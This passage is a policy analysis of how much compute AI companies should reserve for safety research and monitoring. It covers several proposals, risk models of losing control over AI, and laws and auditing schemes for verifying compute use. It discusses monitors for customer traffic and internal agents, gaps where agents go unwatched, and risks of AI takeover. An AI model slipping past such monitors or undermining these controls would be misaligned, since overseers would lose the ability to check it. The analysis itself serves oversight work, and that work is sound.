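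The same revision removed from Anthropic's testing method a promise to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do. The company replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. The new requirement may well produce better tests, but whether the company has met it is a matter of judgment, whereas an outsider could have checked the 1 percent against the company's records.

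A company that makes precise promises will look worse than one that makes vague ones, even if it behaves better. That gives companies a reason to stay vague unless their competitors have to be equally precise.

A goal can be testable without being binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal from February 2026. The goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that found weaknesses in the company's classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside attackers. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing the system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. Readers can compare the result with the original goal, although Anthropic judged its own success.

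Anthropic's current policy also provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether those procedures made anything safer. The policy makes one official responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry it out, but it sets no compute target that a reviewer could check. A safety team that was refused chips could complain that its resources were insufficient, but it could not point to a target that the company had missed.

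## The argument for reserving a share of compute for safety

A compute floor is a rule or promise that at least a stated share of a company's compute goes to safety. The argument for having one rests on five premises:

- AI models become more dangerous as they become more capable.
- Monitoring and safety research reduce the danger.
- Monitoring and safety research both need compute.
- Companies left to themselves give them less compute than the public would want.
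- Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a stated share.

If all five premises are true, companies should give safety more compute than they would otherwise choose to, and should increase the amount as their models improve. But the premises don't determine how much, so anyone who proposes a specific share has to base it on something else.

### How strong the premises are

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that danger grows with capability. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that models won't become better behaved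 as they become more capable. If they do, the danger could grow slowly or even shrink.

The evidence that monitoring works is much better than the evidence that safety research does. Tests measure how often a classifier stops an attack, but nobody has measured how much a safety experiment lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Amodei argues that such experiments have at least become more useful. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

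Monitoring clearly needs compute. Safety research needs less, and at some companies the real shortage may be of good researchers or ideas.

The evidence that companies underspend is mixed. Anthropic wrote that it expected its published measurements, including how it divides its compute, to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. This suggests that competition affects how it uses its chips. But Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This probably works better for practices that job candidates hear about than for the size of a monitoring model.

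A reserved share of compute is easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously. Lifland argues that once auditors verify a company's compute reports, the company can credibly show what percentage goes to AI research. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was too vague for anyone to check this way.

### The shares people have proposed

As Gan notes, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This round fraction reflects a judgement that safety deserves at least half as much as all other AI research. The target is broader than a share of compute for safety, because it includes ethical use and applies to money, so a company could meet it partly by hiring more people.

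The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government set legal minimums for how companies use their compute. For example, companies might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety work, whose code and results they publish. If both are shares of all compute, at most 5 percent remains for capability research. The main purpose is to slow development, and the safety minimum gives companies a useful way to employ chips they can't use to build stronger models. The government would measure the models' capabilities over time and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

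The pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), on the forum LessWrong, asks for less in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. Companies would commit to using 25 percent of their compute for safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests of AI models into one score, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

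The table applies these proposals to the earlier example of a company with 100 units of compute, 50 for research and 50 for customers. Bengio and colleagues propose a share of budgets, which the table applies as a share of compute.

| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's actual safety research in July 2026, for comparison | About 6% of research compute | 3 units |
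| Bengio and colleagues | A third of research budgets | About 17 units |
| ptd | 25% of compute at an ECI score of 205 | 25 units |
| Lifland and colleagues | 25% of compute, in published work | 25 units |

All three proposals would require several times as much safety compute as Anthropic's research figure suggests. The gap is smaller if Anthropic can also count monitoring, which its figure excludes.

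### The comparison with nuclear plants

ptd bases the 25 percent on nuclear power. At the low end, 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's construction cost often goes to safety, and ptd takes the midpoint.

ptd derives the score of 205 by comparing damage. ptd estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster did $700 billion in damage and that the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, did $3 billion to $6 billion. AI damage would have to grow by a factor of 117 to 233 to match Chernobyl, which takes about seven to eight doublings. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, which puts an AI Chernobyl 34 to 39 points above GPT-6 Astra, at a score of 203 to 208.

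ptd acknowledges that this is heavily simplified. The 5-point step comes from METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI models can complete, which used to double with each 5-point rise. A model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. A single hack is also a poor starting point, since a somewhat luckier or unluckier group of thieves would have moved the result by several points.

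A more basic problem with the cost comparison is that nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand certain failures, not to spend a quarter of its budget on safety. The share spent on safety depends on what it costs to meet those requirements. A percentage from nuclear construction therefore shows what one industry paid to meet its safety standards, and AI companies have no comparable standards. Nuclear engineers also know fairly well what a containment building does, whereas AI researchers are still working out which safeguards would control a very capable model. Finally, most of the cost of building a plant comes before it opens, while a monitor needs compute for as long as the model runs.

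The comparison with nuclear power does show that a dangerous industry can operate with a quarter of a major cost going to safety, though nuclear power's expense is one reason there are not more plants. The best idea in ptd is to tie the share to capability. A company can more easily agree to a demanding future share than to an immediate cut in its research, and outsiders can tell when the promise comes due.

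The 25 percent share may take effect too late, however. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at a score of about 210. By ptd's rule, that danger would be only one doubling away when the share took effect. ptd concedes that the proposal is not enough but defends it as something companies might accept and later build on.

### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

Extra compute for safety could come from the compute that serves customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two by how much taking compute from each would lower the chance of a catastrophe for a given loss to customers.

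The model covers the period from when AI can do the work of a programmer to when AI outperforms top experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share means a growing number of chips.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of control over AI. Some of the risk accumulates with every month that a dangerous model is in use. The rest comes with each increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of risk in the same proportion:

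risk per month = (risk from use + risk from new capability) × e^(−S)

Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves all later risk. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something just from observing its models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

learning compared with a 5% share = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

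Doubling the share of compute reserved for safety from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising the share to 25 percent speeds up learning by 62 percent.

### When customers pay

If the company takes the chips for safety from those that serve customers, capability research continues as before and no new capability is delayed. Gan limits the customers' loss to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, the company can devote 14.8 percent of its compute to safety throughout the period, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent.

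It falls further, to 51 percent, if the company does most of the safety research early. The best schedule that Gan tested starts with more than a third of compute going to safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. What the company learns early helps protect it at every later stage. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted at the start, because the company has fewer chips then and its models are weaker.

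Gan repeats the calculation for readers who find 75 percent too pessimistic. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. In both calculations, Gan adds up the risk over the whole period to get a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Safety research cuts H by about 49 percent each time, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the pessimistic case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the other.

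### When capability research pays

Taking chips from capability research slows development, but less than proportionally. In Gan's baseline, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving the research share reduces speed to about 71 percent. The company finishes about four months late. The delay would be seven and a half months if its total compute weren't growing.

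Moving chips from capability research to safety delays dangerous capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one arrives. The delay also prolongs exposure to existing models. With Gan's inputs, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure, so a chip taken from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

But customers also lose when research slows down, because better models reach them later. They may lose further because the delay postpones the point when the company finishes developing its strongest model, no longer needs chips for capability research, and can use them to serve customers.

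Whether it is better to take the compute from customer service or from capability research therefore depends on how much of the company's compute customers could use after development ends. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, they lose less by giving up some service now than by waiting for the extra chips. Below that threshold, they lose little by waiting, and capability research should contribute too.

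| Allocation | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers pay, constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Research pays, constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |
| Customers pay, most safety early | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% | None |

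If customers cannot use any of the freed chips, the best constant allocation takes compute for safety research from capabilities research. It does about three percentage points better than the constant allocation that takes the compute from customers. Spending early gains more than twice as much, so in this model the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from, at least while customers lose little.

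Larger sacrifices change this. When customers give up about 69 percent of their services, they have so little compute left that taking more would sacrifice a lot of value. At that level of sacrifice, the best schedule that also slows capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe to 21 percent, compared with 30 percent if only customers give up compute. These figures assume that customers can use all the freed chips.

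### What Gan assumes

The model's structure implies that a threshold exists, but the numbers depend on inputs that Gan chose or took from others. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, as does the judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match that judgement, so the fall to 51 percent isn't independent evidence that safety research works. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself increase the risk, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

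Other assumptions can reverse the answer about who should pay.

| Assumption | Threshold | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 63.5% | Depends on how many freed chips customers can use |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Research speed responds weakly to compute (exponent 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research speed is proportional to compute (exponent 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
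| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Customers gain little from extra compute (exponent 0.25 instead of 0.5) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Customers gain a lot from extra compute (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |

Some of these alternatives are quite realistic. The switch to capability research comes when research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, and at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from capability research rather than from customers who already face limits. The 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. But estimates of demand for AI services suggest that the value of extra compute to customers falls quickly,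 which also supports Gan's conclusion.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when development ends. In a test where the danger continued, a constant safety share that kept customers' losses within the same limit still left a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The model has a single company making all the choices, and it represents a rival only through a deadline that no capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

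The safety compute Gan describes produces lasting knowledge, but a monitor protects people only while it runs. The advice to spend early and then cut back therefore shouldn't extend to monitoring. A company that reduced its monitoring halfway through development would remove protection just as its models became most dangerous.

### Moving compute from research to customers

Dean and Larsen would take compute from capability research and give most of it to customers. In the earlier invented example, the company's compute changes as follows.

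| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research's share of compute falls by 45 percentage points. Classifiers and other research together gain 15 of those points, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. The classifiers' share grows mainly because there is more traffic to monitor.

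Gan and the AI Futures Project writers Dean and Larsen disagree less than it seems. In Gan's model, the aim is to lower risk with little loss to customers, and slowing development is one way to free up compute for that. For Dean and Larsen, slowing development is the aim. They roughly estimate that capping capability compute at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Gan's formula and other inputs give a similar delay of about nine months for a cut from 64 to 15 percent, though to a different event. Dean and Larsen think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

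Lifland and colleagues' approach would help customers who now run into usage limits and would bring in revenue, so a company could accept it more easily than a rule that took chips from both research and customers. But the company would lose its lead if rivals didn't follow, whereas taking extra safety compute from customers wouldn't slow development at all. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American development would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. American companies would then lose less of their lead over China, but this wouldn't help an American company against a domestic rival that ignored the limit.

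### A cheaper classifier would look like backsliding

A share measures how much compute a company uses for safety, and a company can become safer while using less. Suppose the example company uses 2.5 units of compute on customer classifiers, then develops a classifier that is just as hard to get past but needs only 0.5 units. Its monitoring compute falls by 80 percent. If a rule set a minimum for monitoring alone, the company would have to keep the old classifiers, run pointless checks or break the rule.

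This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to become less reliable once people have a reason to target them. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could distort their compute reports this way without anyone lying.

A floor that covers monitoring and safety research together avoids the worst of the problem. The company can move the 2 units it saved to safety experiments or to monitoring agents it had not been watching. Safety teams then benefit from efficient classifiers, which free up compute for their other work. But the company still has no reason to choose good experiments over useless ones, and it could reach its share by running an unnecessarily large monitor.

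### Whether safety teams could use the compute

If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third, its safety researchers would have more than five times as much compute, but they might not have enough good experiments to run. The returns could also diminish quickly, since under Gan's formula, going from 5 to 25 percent of all compute takes five times as many chips but produces only 1.6 times as much learning.

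OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly asked for more compute and managers refused, which suggests that at least some safety researchers could have used more. Companies could also use compute to run AI agents that do safety research, as that team planned. A shortage of people would then matter less, but only as far as people could trust and check the agents' work.

Companies can more easily find uses for extra monitoring compute because they still review much of their activity only afterward or not at all. The minimum share could also rise in steps, with outsiders checking how well the company used each increase before asking for the next.

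A limit on capability research avoids this difficulty, because if the safety teams run out of useful experiments, the company can use the remaining chips to serve customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example. But a company could obey such a limit without doing any additional safety work.

### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Some safety research makes models more capable, so a larger safety share could speed up the development it is meant to make safer. Gan tested how much this matters for a regulator who must set fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. Across a range of assumptions, not knowing whether safety work also advanced capabilities could raise the chance of catastrophe by 7 to 11 percentage points, compared with the best choice the regulator could make if it knew. When safety work did not advance capabilities, other uncertainties, such as how productive it was,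 raised the risk by about one point at most.

This happens because the side effect changes how much customers lose under a rule. If safety research also improves the models, customers lose less, and the regulator could have required more safety for the same loss. The result depends on the same assumed scenario as the rest of the model, but it suggests that auditors should put more effort into finding side effects than into measuring exactly how productive a safety project is.

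Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful projects as capability research. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check whether a company has published its work, so that the auditors need not decide whether it is really safety research. A company has little reason to hide a valuable training method in its safety budget if it must then share the method with its competitors. Publication could also let outsiders spot the worst abuses.

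One drawback of publication is that competitors could use any safety result that improves models. Some results would reveal weaknesses in safeguards, which is a good reason for the limited exceptions that Lifland and colleagues allow, but each exception reduces what outsiders can check. Companies also could not publish most of what a customer monitor does, because it handles private conversations. The approach therefore suits safety research much better than monitoring.

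### False refusals and surveillance

A company can spend more compute on monitoring without increasing false refusals, for example by running second checks on suspicious requests. False refusals are more likely to increase if it meets its compute floor by adding classifiers for more topics. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and uses ten classifiers, each of which wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of them. If no two classifiers block the same harmless request, together they would block 50,000 harmless requests a day, compared with 5,000 for a single classifier.

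The privacy objection is harder to answer. A company with a larger monitoring budget can have capable models read whole conversations that a small detector would previously only have scored. Checking that companies meet the floor also creates records. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log which account used which model, how much text the model processed and whether the company later trained on that text. The log would also include the conversation, except for customers whose contracts rule out storing their data.

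An auditor mostly needs the quantities, and could work from totals and a small sample of conversations. A legislature could go further and exclude customer monitoring from the required minimum, so that companies had to meet it with safety research and monitoring of their own agents. Companies would then gain nothing by reading more customer conversations just to reach the minimum. But this rule would do nothing to stop companies from removing classifiers for biological weapons, which was Amodei's original worry.

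### Setting a standard for results

Governments could instead require companies to achieve a certain level of safety, however much compute that takes. Lifland and colleagues regard compute shares as an imperfect substitute for this and would prefer a limit on risk, as assessed by independent experts. For example, a company might have to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month. Even that limit would allow a total risk of up to about 17 percent over 18 months.

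A limit on risk rewards companies for choices that don't count toward a reserved share of compute. A company could choose a safer design that was ten times less efficient and get credit for the lower risk. It could also keep building stronger models when it had good evidence that this was safe, and use them for safety research.

Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so the estimate depends heavily on the assessor's starting assumptions, as Gan's two scenarios show. After the company has moved compute to early safety research, the risk averages about 4 percent a month in the pessimistic scenario and about 0.8 percent in the other. The company makes nearly the same choices in both, but a pessimistic assessor would find it far over the limit on average, while the other would find it within the limit. Lifland and colleagues accept that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the rule more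 vulnerable to an incompetent or ill-intentioned government. They would start with simpler rules, including compute shares, while assessors prepared.

Results are much easier to measure for customer classifiers. Testers can record how long experts take to get past a classifier, how many dangerous requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. A standard could set limits on all three, which would protect the public from attacks and customers from excessive refusals. Anthropic's promise about the robustness of its weapons classifiers is a simple standard of this kind.

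Safety research has no equivalent test. Gan notes that the useful measure would be how much a piece of work lowers the assessed risk, and that the number of papers or completed tests is a poor substitute. A compute share is also a crude measure, but auditors can count chip-hours.

Anthropic has adopted another kind of rule, a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of later models. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate, since even six generations of models would add up to only 12 weeks of waiting. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months per model for a similar rule. A waiting period gives safety researchers time with a new model before it speeds up capability research,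 but it doesn't give them any more compute, so it would work best alongside a compute floor.

Different kinds of safety work probably need different rules. Customer classifiers should meet a standard for results, and a company that meets it with less compute should be free to use the rest elsewhere. For internal agents, a rule could require live monitoring of all high-risk work and regular tests of how many harmful actions the monitors miss. A minimum share of compute makes the most sense for safety research, because its results are the hardest to measure and its chips are the easiest to take away when a training run falls behind.

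## How safety compute could be required and checked

The main laws on advanced AI in the United States and the European Union mostly require companies to describe how they manage serious risks and then do what they described. None of these laws sets a minimum amount of safety compute.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue whose models took a very large amount of compute to train. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, the company's measures against catastrophic risks, its use of outside assessors, and how it judges whether its safeguards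 are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally.

SB 53 doesn't specifically require classifiers or monitors for agents. But a company must follow its own framework, so if the framework describes a classifier, the company has to run it. The company can drop that commitment by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

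The law also concerns only very large harms. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Fraud and fake intimate images usually fall outside this definition.

Legislators softened the bill before it passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that companies use internally. Companies instead send a confidential summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public therefore learns least about internal agents, where OpenAI had its most serious monitoring gap.

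A $1 million penalty is small for a leading developer. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish a framework. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

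Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York has such a requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

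The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these developers report directly to regulators, whereas California requires public reports. A voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply, mentions monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. It also calls for companies to give the people who manage these risks appropriate resources, including computing resources. This comes closer to a rule on safety compute than anything in the three state laws, but the code does not specify an amount.

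| Law | Safety framework | Monitoring | Outside audit | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, public | Only if the company's framework includes it | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, public | No specific duty | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from 2028) | Yes, public | No specific duty | Yes, every year | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for the regulator | One possible safeguard | Outside tests of many models, but no annual audit like Illinois's | None, though the code mentions computing resources |

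### Four rules and a cheaper classifier

Legislators who wanted to go further could require companies to run classifiers, test how well their safeguards hold, devote a minimum amount of compute to safety, or disclose how they use their compute. These rules have different effects when a company finds a way to monitor with less compute.

Suppose the company in the earlier example uses 2.5 of its 100 units of compute on customer classifiers, which is 5 percent of its customer inference. It then develops a classifier that works equally well on 1.25 units. A rival also halves its classifier's compute, but by using a smaller model that misses twice as many dangerous requests.

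| Rule | Company with the equally good classifier | Rival with the worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to run classifiers | Complies | Complies |
| Test of how well safeguards hold | Passes | Fails, if the test is hard enough |
| Monitoring floor of 5% of customer inference | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Floor for all safety compute | Complies if it moves 1.25 units to other safety work | Complies if it does the same |
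| Duty to disclose compute | Complies and reports 2.5% | Complies and reports 2.5% |

Only the test distinguishes the two companies. A duty to run classifiers is the easiest rule to enforce, and it would stop a company from removing its classifiers altogether, which was Amodei's worry. But it gives the rival no reason to keep a good classifier. The two floors and the disclosure rule measure compute, so they don't distinguish an improvement from a cut.

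A test of customer classifiers doesn't need to be very large. Suppose the old classifier misses 5 percent of dangerous test requests and the rival's misses 10 percent. With 100 requests, the old one would usually miss between 1 and 9 and the rival's between 4 and 16, so a tester could easily confuse them. With 1,000 requests, the ranges would be about 36 to 64 and 81 to 119, which don't overlap. Keeping the test realistic is harder, because attackers change their methods when a classifier blocks them. Testers therefore have to keep attacking the system as well as running a fixed set of questions.

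A disclosure rule would be much more useful if companies also had to publish test results with their compute figures. Readers could then tell whether a company that halved its safety compute had kept the same level of protection or reduced it.

### Logging and classifying the compute

Any rule about compute, whether it sets a minimum or requires disclosure, needs figures that outsiders can trust. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 proposal for "verified compute allocation disclosures" is the most detailed plan for producing them.

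The process starts with a database of all the compute a company uses. Each job has an entry that records its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time it ran, and whether it was research and development, inference for customers, internal inference or monitoring. For research jobs, Dean and Larsen would also record the owner, the code and data, any agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started.

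Suppose an agent runs an experiment on 200 GPUs for 50 hours. The database records the 10,000 GPU-hours, the researcher responsible and the agent that launched the experiment. If a monitor uses 300 GPU-hours to check the agent, that use gets its own entry, linked to the agent's work. An auditor can then search for agents with no linked monitoring, which a total for the whole company would not reveal.

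The company next converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI models and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. AI models would do much of the sorting, because an advanced AI company runs too many jobs for people to read every entry. Human reviewers could concentrate on the largest jobs, where a mistake would change the totals most.

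### Publishing the totals

The company would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen want each report to explain how the company and its auditor reached the figures, estimate the error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

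This sample could be a strong check. If a share f of the supposedly non-capability compute really goes to capability research, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws lands on it is

1 − (1 − f)^30.

If 10 percent of the compute a company reports as safety work is actually capability research, a published sample has a 96 percent chance of exposing it. At 2 percent, the chance falls to 45 percent, but a company that published a new sample every two weeks would be very likely to expose the problem within half a year. The calculation assumes that readers can recognise capability research from a short description, which they might not be able to do if the company describes a project blandly enough.

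Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the figures where misreporting carries penalties. They would begin with the framework that SB 53 already requires, then move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties. They expect a chief executive who signs such a report to want more internal checks, to avoid unknowingly publishing something false. This seems reasonable, since listed companies already face legal risks over their accounts.

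Lifland considers publication desirable but not strictly necessary. Auditors or a government could use confidential figures to enforce a limit. The public would then have to trust whoever enforced it, and outside researchers could not compare companies.

### What an auditor can establish

According to Lifland, an auditor has to check that the compute it can see matches the company's report, and that the company isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see. The second check matters for monitoring too, because a company could run every required monitor in its main data centres and switch them off elsewhere.

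Chips are easier to check than most other parts of AI development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. It notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. An auditor can compare a company's log with its chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills.

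Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is strong enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to get around it. They estimate that further measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but nobody has tested this estimate on a real company. They worry most that capability research could be done on compute outside the company, or that the company could classify it as something else. They also mention dishonest executives and employees who conceal work from their own managers. They published quickly and write in the blog version that they are "not very confident" in any particular detail.

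An error of this size matters much more for some rules than for others. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, an auditor could easily confirm that capability research had fallen from 64 percent to about 19 percent. But a reported 4 percent for safety research could be anything from zero to 10 percent, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the company had met a small minimum.

A minimum for safety is easier to audit than a maximum for capability research, because the auditor can start with the jobs that the company puts forward as safety work and check that they are genuine. In the example, that means examining 4 percent of the compute. To enforce a maximum, the auditor would have to search all of it for capability research that the company might have hidden or mislabelled. Hidden compute also does less harm under a minimum. If the company conceals a tenth of its chips, a true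 safety share of 4 percent looks like 4.4 percent.

More ambitious verification would use technical tools to confirm what chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), LessWrong, 2026) reports that these tools aren't ready to deploy. The post is about treaties between countries that might cheat and would not let each other's inspectors read their code. An auditor with a legal right to enter a company, read its records and question its staff can begin without these tools.

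### Who pays the auditor

Auditor independence is already a practical problem. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing METR used to investigate the Hugging Face incident. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator that relies on a company for both access and money has a lot to lose by displeasing it. That amount would be substantial for most nonprofits, though trivial for OpenAI, so auditors will need another source of funds.

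California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Anthropic has proposed a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, so that a company can't choose the most lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would also bar evaluators from having financial ties to the companies they assess. Assigning auditors seems particularly useful for compute reports, because they depend heavily on how strictly the auditor classifies borderline projects.

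Independent oversight also needs consequences for a company that gets a bad report. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's oversight of Anthropic and bank regulation. Bank supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power. Karpf is right, although bad publicity can also hurt a company that is about to sell shares.

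### Amodei's move from transparency to binding rules

Amodei once argued against detailed safety rules because, as he explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers of AI would take or which tests and safeguards would work. A law written then might have created a lot of low-value compliance work and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including those in California, New York and Illinois, and expected legislators to use what they learned to write more precise rules later.

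By June 2026, Amodei thought it was time for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could find serious flaws in widely used software. He compares advanced models to aircraft, which must undergo outside testing and meet safety standards before anyone can fly in them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes legislation that would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would publish frameworks and regular risk reports, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of their work. The government could block a dangerous model or deter its release.

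Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. This would change the incentives far more than California's $1 million maximum penalty. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so a fine of 1 percent would have been $650 million. Anthropic could save at most $135 million a quarter by removing its classifiers, according to the earlier rough estimate.

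The summary Anthropic published sets no share of compute for safety and no minimum for monitoring. This fits Amodei's view that rules should aim at specific dangers. It also benefits Anthropic, which is short of chips, by leaving it free to decide how to use them.

On 30 November, Amodei went further in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, naming five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and would check whether safeguards were adequate and worked as the company described. They may be the most valuable of the five elements for monitoring, because their access could let them find an agent system that nobody was watching.

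The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help develop its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day period could grow over time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate, with large uncertainty, that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Even this rule needs good compute records, since an auditor has to confirm that no internal job is using the restricted model.

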